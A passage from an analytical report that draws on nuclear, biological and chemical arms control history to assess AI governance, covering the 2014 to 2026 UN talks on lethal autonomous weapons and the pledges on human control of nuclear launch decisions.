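To win the Joint Chiefs' support for the 1963 test ban, Kennedy promised them an aggressive programme of underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. In a similar bargain over AI, a government would accept a rule on autonomous weapons while promising its armed forces a free hand with frontier models. Kimball and Boese add that the treaty unexpectedly weakened public pressure for a full ban, because it ended the most visible and hated part of the arms race. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground tests routine, though they consider it a success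 for public health. They cite a tentative official estimate that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

Kimball and Boese also credit the treaty with setting a precedent for later agreements between bitter rivals. The CNAS study similarly argues that each successful Cold War treaty improved the odds of the next. The 1963 treaty may have both made it easier to agree on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and missiles in 1972, and made a complete test ban seem less urgent.

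One weakness in the argument about lost pressure is that public alarm was near its peak in 1963 and still didn't get Khrushchev to accept a single inspector or the Joint Chiefs to give up testing. Officials also stayed interested afterwards. In July 1965 the arms control agency drew up three new proposals, including a ban on tests above seismic magnitude 4.5 that would need no inspections. The agency estimated that instruments would fail to identify only about nine events above that size each year. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara supported the idea, but the Joint Chiefs said it would let the Soviets catch up in small weapons. The military value of testing seems to explain the proposal's failure better than public indifference does.

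The next limit came in 1974, when the superpowers agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* notes that the United States strongly opposed a 1988 proposal to extend the 1963 treaty to all environments. Governments signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, 33 years after the partial one.

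The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first. Nine of them, including the United States, China and India, had not done so by the end of August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Even so, there have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the three decades since 1996, and only North Korea has tested in this century. That restraint may not last. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* reports that President Trump suggested in October 2025 that he would order American testing to resume.

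Opponents of a full ban also still use an argument from 1958, when the physicist Edward Teller warned that a state could muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb inside a large cavity. This method, called decoupling, weakens the tremor. Daley notes that the effect is real, but that its usefulness for cheating depends on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favourable to cheating. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes a recent American experiment meant to help detect such tests, which China has been accused of conducting in secret. Detection has improved enormously since 1958, but sceptics can still worry that a small enough explosion might go undetected.

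### Biological weapons first, chemical weapons later

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but let states keep them. Diplomats kept discussing the two together until 1968, when Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons.

Biological weapons looked easier to give up than gas. They take days to act, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, and no major Western army relied on them. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Gas, by contrast, had proved effective in the First World War. According to the CNAS study, even the threat of gas makes enemy troops fight in masks, which restrict their vision and worsen their aim. States with large stocks of gas wanted proof that their rivals would destroy theirs.

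The Soviet Union and several non-aligned countries objected at first that a separate treaty on biological weapons would delay a ban on chemical weapons. The drafters responded with Article IX of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which obliges its members to negotiate in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons. The 1963 test-ban treaty contains a weaker promise. Its preamble, reproduced in the National Archives' *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space*, describes the parties as "determined to continue negotiations", but no article requires them to.

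The 1972 convention provided no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets signed and then secretly expanded their programme, partly through a network of nominally civilian institutes called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

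Western governments had thought that biological weapons were of too little use for anyone to bother cheating, but the Soviet Union, their main rival, did cheat. An AI rule that relies on a weapon's low military value to make up for poor verification could fail in the same way, since rivals may value the weapon differently. Verification is also hard to add later. Talks on an inspection protocol for the convention collapsed in 2001. Daley blames disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls, as well as the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe found in telling peaceful biology from military work.

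The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It requires members to declare their stocks, destroy them under inspection and accept inspections at short notice if another member accuses them of cheating. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023. Some members, notably Syria, have cheated, but the convention's inspectors can investigate.

### Why the chemical ban came sooner

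| | Nuclear tests | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Partial treaty | 1963 | 1972 |
| What it left out | Underground tests | Chemical weapons |
| Promise to continue | In the preamble | In a binding article |
| Wider treaty | 1996, after 33 years | 1993, after 21 years |
| Condition for entry into force | Ratification by 44 named states | Ratification by any 65 states |
| In force | No | Since 1997 |

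Nine years of the 12-year difference in waiting time arose only because the test-ban treaty was signed nine years earlier, so they can't be credited to the binding promise. The two wider treaties came within four years of each other, soon after the Cold War ended, and better relations between the superpowers probably helped both more than anything in the partial treaties did.

The duty to negotiate was still useful, since it kept chemical weapons on the diplomatic agenda and gave other states grounds for complaint. The 1993 convention cites it. But for about 15 years it led to talks and no treaty. Prospects for a treaty improved in the late 1980s, after Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran and the Soviets under Mikhail Gorbachev accepted short-notice inspections. In 1990 the superpowers agreed to destroy most of their own stocks. By then gas was worth less to them than in 1972, because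 well-equipped troops could protect themselves and old shells were expensive to store.

Nuclear testing lost its value to the major powers later, once they had tested hundreds of designs and could increasingly rely on computer simulation. India had held only one test by 1996 and refused to accept the treaty. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, India objected to the rule on entry into force and to the lack of a disarmament commitment by the nuclear powers. That rule gives each of 44 states a veto, and the treaty is still not in force. The chemical convention would not be in force either if it had needed ratification by the same 44, since Israel has never ratified it and Egypt and North Korea have never joined.

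Falling military value and acceptable inspections therefore explain more than the written promise does. The failure of 1965 showed that inspections alone were not enough. On this reading, the outlook for general AI is poor because governments think its military value is rising. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, cites Vladimir Putin's prediction that whichever power leads in AI will dominate the global order.

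### How far the comparison with AI goes

Two cases cannot establish a rule, especially when the end of the Cold War was a major cause of both outcomes. We also cannot know whether a full test ban would have come sooner without the partial treaty of 1963. In both cases, the part left unfinished had belonged to the original proposal. Diplomats had discussed underground tests together with all other nuclear tests, and chemical weapons together with biological ones. General AI would be in a similar position only if a weapons treaty included a duty to negotiate about it.

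Researchers disagree about whether nuclear history is any guide to AI. McNamara, an analyst at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reports that critics consider the comparison a distraction from the new kinds of rules AI needs. Governments build and closely guard nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI, much of which is fairly easy to copy. McNamara accepts those differences but thinks both critics and supporters compare too narrowly. Cold War rivals reduced risks through small reciprocal steps, scientists helped design the safeguards, and a taboo developed around nuclear weapons. McNamara thinks all three could be useful for AI.

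Daley makes a different distinction, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Arms control history is useful for working out what inspectors need to see, what secrets they might learn and how much doubt is tolerable, and Daley applies it to monitoring the computing power used for AI. But some Cold War treaties rested on a rough balance in which each side could destroy the other. A country that expects a lasting monopoly from winning the AI race has much less reason to accept limits. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to change that expectation, which is a serious problem for the stepping-stone claim.

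Technical preparation is the part of the test-ban story that AI negotiators could copy most easily. Long before governments were ready to sign the 1996 treaty, an international Group of Scientific Experts began two decades of work developing and testing detection methods that the treaty later adopted. Daley recommends similar joint trials for AI, but in short cycles, because methods that took 20 years to develop would arrive too late.

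## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since May 2014. These talks are the longest-running attempt at a narrow rule for military AI, which makes them the best available test of whether states can agree on one. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention is only a framework. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) explains that the actual rules are in five protocols, each for one kind of weapon. One protocol bans blinding lasers, and campaigners want a new one for autonomous weapons.

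The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. They decide by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. A deal was therefore likely to have weak terms that every party could accept, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The consensus rule is probably also why the strongest military powers take part, since nobody can outvote them.

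### From expert meetings to an agreed text

States began the talks without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons. At the 2014 meeting, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, offered a working definition: weapons that can independently select and attack targets. The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and its progress was slow. In August 2018, delegates from 88 states argued past one in the morning and agreed only to keep exploring "options for an outcome", UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* reports. The group produced some general principles in 2019. At the convention's five-yearly review conference in 2021, Japan, the United States and others blocked any move towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported.

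In November 2023 the parties gave the group the more modest job of writing "a set of elements of an instrument", leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) that this tied the convention to three years of low ambition, with ten days of meetings a year.

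The modest job suited the group. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the states' proposals into a single draft, and delegates spent most of their 30 days of formal meetings amending it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* transcribes his account of the process at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. A year later the number had grown to 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

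The group adopted its report in the early hours of Saturday 5 September 2026, officially still Friday 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. To get consensus, supporters of a treaty accepted many cuts. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for removing references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed some of the most fundamental changes at the last minute. Türkiye joined the consensus but said on the record that the text created no new obligations and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

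Removing "design and development" reduces what the text could do about general AI. The agreed elements now mainly cover how armed forces use a weapon, so a company that trains a general-purpose model would have little to comply with, even if a later treaty made every element binding. The elements also differ from the 1972 ban on biological weapons, whose Article IX committed states to negotiate on chemical weapons next. The last draft published before 2026, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained no similar duty to negotiate on AI outside weapons.

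### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The chair's wording, quoted in Sari (2026), defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and connected components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening. A decision-support system falls outside this definition because a human still approves the attack.

The September text uses the phrase "is capable of", which the chair explained for the record as referring to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's purpose or main function. It also refused to exclude a weapon merely because an army can use it without killing anyone, for instance to destroy equipment.

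In 2025, delegates argued for much of a week over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. Each extra verb narrows the definition, because a weapon must perform every listed function to count. Adding "identify" could exclude a device that fires at whatever trips its sensor, since it arguably engages a target without identifying anything. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair put "identify" back in the December 2025 draft and added a paragraph on how much a human can decide in advance before a weapon stops being autonomous.

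In the September text, that paragraph still counts a weapon as autonomous if a human has only set the characteristics of its potential targets. Its second sentence makes an exception for a weapon that attacks a specific target, or a "specific group of targets", that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves. The chair gave the example of a particular formation that those people had identified.

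If a drone can home in on a vehicle without a radio link, its status depends on what the operator approved before the link went down.

| What the operator approves | What the drone then does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| One tank, seen on video | Follows that tank and hits it | No |
| A convoy of six vehicles, seen on video | Picks one of the six | No, on the chair's reading |
| An area on a map and the category "armoured vehicles" | Searches the area and attacks what it classifies as armoured | Yes |

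An operator who approves only a target area is therefore using an autonomous weapon. The convoy is the difficult case. If it moves at 30 kilometres an hour and the drone arrives 20 seconds after the operator last saw it, the vehicles are within about 170 metres of where they were. If the drone takes 20 minutes, they could be up to 10 kilometres away, and the area they might be in is 3,600 times larger. By then some vehicles may have turned off and others joined. The drone has to work out for itself which ones belong to the group, and that is hard to distinguish from searching for a category of target.

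Ireland called the exception a loophole for this reason. At a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate said that the operator's assessment degrades the longer a system operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed tying the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh, the Red Cross and others preferred "group of specific targets", which would require a human to have picked out each vehicle. The chair kept his own word order and relied on his spoken explanation, which a court or a later chair might give less weight than the text.

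Another problem with his emphasis on capability is that a drone with a search mode is capable of identifying and selecting targets even when its operator uses it against one tank. On a strict reading, the first two rows of the table are then "no" only for a drone that cannot do what the third row describes. But manufacturers can add or disable a search mode in software, and the text does not make clear whether a drone is "capable" of something it could do after an update.

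In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose a separate, behaviour-based definition for autonomous weapons that use modern AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They argue that existing frameworks group these with conventional autonomous weapons, although AI brings its own risks, such as poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings. The Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters, arguably fits the Geneva wording even though it uses no modern AI.

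The Geneva definition should stay useful for longer because it does not depend on any particular technique, but the technical definition is closer to the Red Cross's concern. In March 2026 the ICRC (2026) singled out weapons whose functioning machine learning can change after activation, because a user who cannot predict or explain what such a weapon will do has lost control over its effects. A rule for these weapons would need terms like predictability and explainability, which the group deleted in September. States could still add a technical annex to the Geneva definition, but they would first have to restore language that Russia and the United States had wanted removed.

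### Two tiers of rules, and how much human control

Most supporters of a treaty want two tiers. The first would prohibit some autonomous weapons, and the second would regulate the rest. The September text keeps this structure, but its first tier contains little that is new.

The December 2025 draft prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that armed forces cannot otherwise use in line with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. Using such weapons is already illegal. The draft added a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Brazil regretted that the September version left out this ban, even though it thought existing law already implied one.

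The second tier of the draft listed practical measures. Armed forces should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can carry out on its own. They should be able to deactivate the system in time, and it should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for instance by learning as it goes. In the drone example, a ten-minute limit on the operation would prevent the worst of the problem with the moving convoy. France said in September that the limit on changes to the mission was among the points still missing from the agreed text.

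The Red Cross would go further than the September text. Its August working paper (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. A tank is military by nature, whereas a house becomes a military target only if fighters use it, which is much harder for software to judge. Under the Red Cross rule, an army could send the drone after armoured vehicles but not after infantry. The September text would allow both if the army complied with existing law. This is the most important substantive difference between the two, and the line is fairly clear compared with most in this field.

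States agreed more easily on human control, mainly because the wording is so flexible. The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Campaigners had wanted "meaningful human control", while American policy has long referred to "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and then do nothing more, but control suggests that someone can still step in. "Context-appropriate" makes the amount required depend on the circumstances, so in practice the state concerned decides.

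The September text requires control and human judgement but does not settle what counts as meeting that requirement. Italy's delegate noted that people can exercise both directly or indirectly. Russia said that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves, and Türkiye put on record that the text does not require constant direct control. Mexico wanted a clearer definition, and Panama regretted the lack of guidance on applying the requirement. An officer who approved the search area, checked the map for villages and set a time limit could plausibly claim to have met it. An officer who only approved the area could plausibly claim the same if their government interpreted the requirement loosely.

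### The votes in New York

All UN members can vote in the General Assembly and none has a veto, but its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. The Assembly adopted its first such resolution in December 2023, with 152 states in favour. On 29 October 2026, a new resolution received 163 votes in favour and 5 against. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites this total as evidence of broad political support.

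The 2026 vote took place in the First Committee, where states consider disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. Attendance differs between the two, so the figures don't show that 11 states changed their minds. In the committee, the resolution received 164 votes in 2023, 161 in 2024 according to Stop Killer Robots, and 156 in 2025. By this measure, support in 2026 has returned to its 2023 level, but the request has become more ambitious. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report from the Secretary-General, while the Red Cross, in a statement quoted by Anews, described the 2026 one as a call to negotiate an instrument.

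The totals also obscure the most important change. The United States voted for the resolution in 2023, under President Biden, and against it in 2025, under President Trump. This changes the count by one, but American opposition weakens a treaty on autonomous weapons far more than opposition from a state without such weapons.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Campaign groups also asked for a one-year mandate in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. About 100 states supported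 binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, Reuters, 2026).

A dispute over procedure took up the start of the week. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. On Monday, Russia blocked the agenda. The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so his judgement of the outcome is not neutral, but he gives the successive wordings.

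The conference began with a proposal to negotiate a protocol. By Thursday evening, the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday, delegates discussed a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed able to explain the term. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", wording that no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

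The expert group now has until 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. It will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

In September, Russia's delegate had said that existing humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI, that there was no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages for reducing harm. Israel has argued along similar lines for years, and the United States has also argued that existing law is enough. The American delegate was more positive about the talks and praised the new definition as flexible and clear. But the United States wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon, and it asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings.

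China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. France would have accepted negotiations but was ready to settle for less. Opposition to an early treaty was therefore wider than the vote in New York suggests, although Russia and the United States did the most to weaken the text.

The September agreement on a definition hardly softened these countries' opposition to a treaty, even though they had helped write it, which suggests that the lack of a definition was not their main objection. The claim that existing law is enough is more serious. A machine that distinguished soldiers from civilians better than a frightened conscript could save lives, and a badly drafted ban might prevent that. But a state confident that its weapons will comply with existing law gives up little by accepting a binding rule that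 repeats it. Governments that resist even such a rule seem to want to keep their military options open, though they may also fear that a narrow treaty would grow stricter later.

### Checking a property of software

The agreed elements provide few ways to check compliance. The December draft relied on each state to review its own weapons for legality and investigate its own incidents. States could exchange information voluntarily, subject to the protection of national security and commercial secrets. Türkiye stated for the record in September that the text does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

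Inspectors would struggle even with better access, because the same drone can either follow one approved tank or search an area for tanks. Observers on the battlefield might notice that it kept attacking after its radio link had failed, which shows that software guided the last part of the flight, but they could not tell what the operator had approved before that. The evidence would be in the operator's orders and the drone's logs. The September deletions include the reference to traceability, which might have led to a duty to keep such logs.

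Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control gives an idea of how serious this is. The model assumes that a rival always sees a finished weapon, but the rival may never notice a search mode in a drone. Suppose that adding one costs almost nothing and always works, that the rival notices with probability $\sigma$, and that a state which gets away with it keeps the benefits of the deal as well as the weapon. Their condition for a deal without inspections then reduces to

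$$S \;\ge\; \frac{W-V}{\sigma}$$

Here $S$ is what the deal is worth to the state, and $W-V$ is how much better off the state is with the weapon than under punishment without it. If a rival would notice one violation in ten, the deal has to be worth ten times that advantage.

A rule can survive without inspectors when the weapon it bans offers little military advantage, and the ban on blinding lasers is consistent with this. Autonomy offers a larger advantage because it lets a drone finish its attack when the enemy jams the radio link, which has become routine in Ukraine. Armies might find it easier to keep a rule against targeting people than a rule against all autonomy, because they could still use autonomous weapons against vehicles and radars. Compliance would be no easier to inspect, however, since software that recognises a truck needs only new training data to recognise a person.

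A rule can influence behaviour without inspections, because armies train officers in the laws of war and some manufacturers and investors avoid weapons that most countries have banned. These effects are stronger in states that care about their reputation, which may not be the states that worry their neighbours most.

### Delay, progress or another treaty

Critics see the November outcome as another delay while the weapons spread. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Activists say drones that can strike independently are already in use in some conflicts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity but was less dismissive of the overall process.

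Defenders answer that the convention now has content it lacked for a decade. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The group's mandate has advanced a little, from writing elements of an instrument in 2023 to writing the instrument itself. A definition that Russia and the United States have both accepted is also useful, because neither can easily dismiss it later as the invention of campaigners.

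The critics have the stronger case on binding rules. Russia will have the same veto in 2028 that it used in 2026, and two more years of work give it no obvious reason to change its mind. The defenders will have been right to be patient if the next drafts restore prohibitions and a duty to keep records. If the group instead spends another 20 or 30 days on the meaning of "control", it will also have used up diplomatic time that could have gone to other AI questions. Panama made a similar point in September, when it suggested cutting the group to five days a year if its mandate stayed the same, because Geneva's disarmament calendar was already crowded.

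The alternative is to write a treaty outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots (2026) proposed a conference open to all states if consensus failed. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions are good precedents, since governments negotiated them separately after talks under the convention had disappointed them. A hundred willing states could adopt a two-tier treaty without Russia's consent, and could start from the September definition and restore what the group had deleted.

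The main objection, which Singapore's delegate made in September, is that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed out. South Korea warned against splitting the work between several forums, as did South Africa, even though it wants a treaty. The landmine ban supports both sides. Most countries joined it and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 five European members that border Russia, including Finland and Poland, decided to withdraw because they thought they might need mines against a neighbour that had never given them up. States in the same position would probably hesitate to give up autonomous drones.

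## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

Russia and the United States have both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but both say that humans must stay in control of nuclear weapons. China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan say much the same. Of all the proposed limits on military AI, this one is the narrowest, because it covers a single decision that very few people can make, and it is the one on which rival powers have come closest to agreeing.

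### One sentence from Lima

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The quoted sentence does not mention AI, although the sentences before and after it do. On military AI in general, they stressed only that countries should develop it prudently and responsibly.

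Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary made the same point, so both governments have endorsed it. But a meeting summary isn't legally binding, and the sentence doesn't define human control or give either side a way to check the other's compliance. It also covers only the launch decision. An AI system could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and this would be consistent with the sentence as long as a person then made the decision.

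The promise required little of either country. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither had been about to hand its nuclear weapons over to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called the principle "a good place to start". Still, it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to a White House briefing archived by the American Presidency Project, and they made it while they still disagreed over export controls.

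Turning the principle into rules has proved harder. As of its last review in July 2026, 20 months after the Lima meeting, the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that there are no agreed definitions and that the major nuclear states are not actively discussing how to apply or enforce the principle.

### What the other nuclear states have promised

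The United States, Britain and France had gone further in August 2022, promising in a joint paper to keep humans in control of and involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. That promise covers at least some warnings and intelligence reports, because they inform a decision. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, say the Lima statement echoes the joint paper, but the Lima wording is much narrower.

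The US Congress put a version of the principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That wording covers the execution of a decision but not the advice a president receives. In May 2026 the Trump administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for both informing and executing such decisions.

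Russia said in 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, but it opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because they have no clear legal definition. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. India and Pakistan have endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association lists no such declaration from Israel or North Korea.

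"In the loop" has a fairly clear meaning for a drone. Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human operator must select and authorise the targets. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop the machine. Neither term is easy to apply to a warning centre. An officer who passes on a computer's alarm is in the loop in some sense, even if they cannot tell whether the alarm is right. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds that states have neither clarified their own positions nor agreed on what these terms mean.

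### Why supporters of human control voted no

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other nuclear states abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

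The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes the Lima statement with approval but asks for much more. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", the networks leaders use to follow events and send orders. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines that put human control and oversight into practice, and to voluntarily tell other states how they are doing so.

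France explained the three Western votes in a joint *Explanation of vote* (2025). Its only stated objection was that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and it then repeated the 2022 promise. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, according to the United Nations transcript *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland voted in favour but would have liked more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. It also thought the text left out what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons.

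The missing benefits are probably only part of the explanation. The three governments' own promise lets them decide which actions count as "critical". The resolution would have them accept a standard for the whole command system and report on it to states without nuclear weapons. The United States was more open about its reasons for opposing a broader resolution on military AI that autumn. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Britain and France did not oppose the broader resolution, which suggests that they objected more to UN scrutiny of their nuclear forces than to UN discussion of AI.

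Mexico had already weakened its text to win these countries over. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear states had not supported it anyway. The resolution still affirms that measures to reduce nuclear risk "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament", a principle relevant to any partial rule. A treaty on military AI could include a similar sentence about general AI without demanding much of anyone, although it would be weaker than the duty to negotiate contained in the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

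The Assembly also put the subject on its provisional agenda for 2026. On 19 October, in that session's disarmament debate, India said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on every nuclear state to keep its arsenal under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

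### From the sensor to the launch order

A nuclear launch follows a series of steps. Sensors detect something unusual, and a warning centre judges whether it is an attack. Advisers then estimate what the enemy intends and set out options, a leader decides, and the command system sends the order to the crews. AI could be used at any of these steps, and the three main texts cover different parts of the process.

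| Link | What AI might do | Lima statement | US, British and French promise | 2025 resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Classify a radar track as a missile | No | If "critical" | If warning counts as part of the command system |
| Advice | Predict the enemy's next move and rank responses | No | If "critical" | Probably |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
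| Launch | Send and carry out the order | Unclear | If "critical" | Yes |

Even where the answer is yes, the texts require human control and do not ban AI.

Errors at the warning stage can make the human decision much less of a safeguard. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

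$$\frac{0.0001}{0.0001+0.9999\times0.001}\approx 9\%$$

If engineers had tested the system on equal numbers of attacks and quiet days, 99.9% of its alarms in the test would have been genuine. A president with ten minutes to decide might hear that figure and never learn what share of alarms would be genuine in actual use. This could happen even though the president would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

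The same arithmetic supports the Western point about benefits. If better software reduced false alarms to one per 100,000 days without an attack, about 91% of alarms would be genuine. A ban on AI in warning systems could therefore make an accidental war more likely. This depends on how the software would perform in a real attack, for which there is no data.

### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

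The Soviet Union automated part of this chain decades before modern AI. Its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and in the mid-1980s the military introduced a system called Perimeter. According to former Soviet officers, commanders would switch it on during a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the general staff, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners reportedly considered and rejected a version without a crew.

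Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat the dead hand (Perimeter) as a precedent for automating launch decisions. By these accounts it was only a partial precedent, because the crew made the final decision. Perimeter would probably satisfy the Lima statement, even though the crew would have had little information beyond what the system gave them.

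It also had an advantage, because a leader who is confident that retaliation will follow even after their own death has less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Automating one link in the chain may therefore reduce the pressure on the human at another, and a rule based only on how much of the chain is automated would not account for this.

### A promise nobody can check

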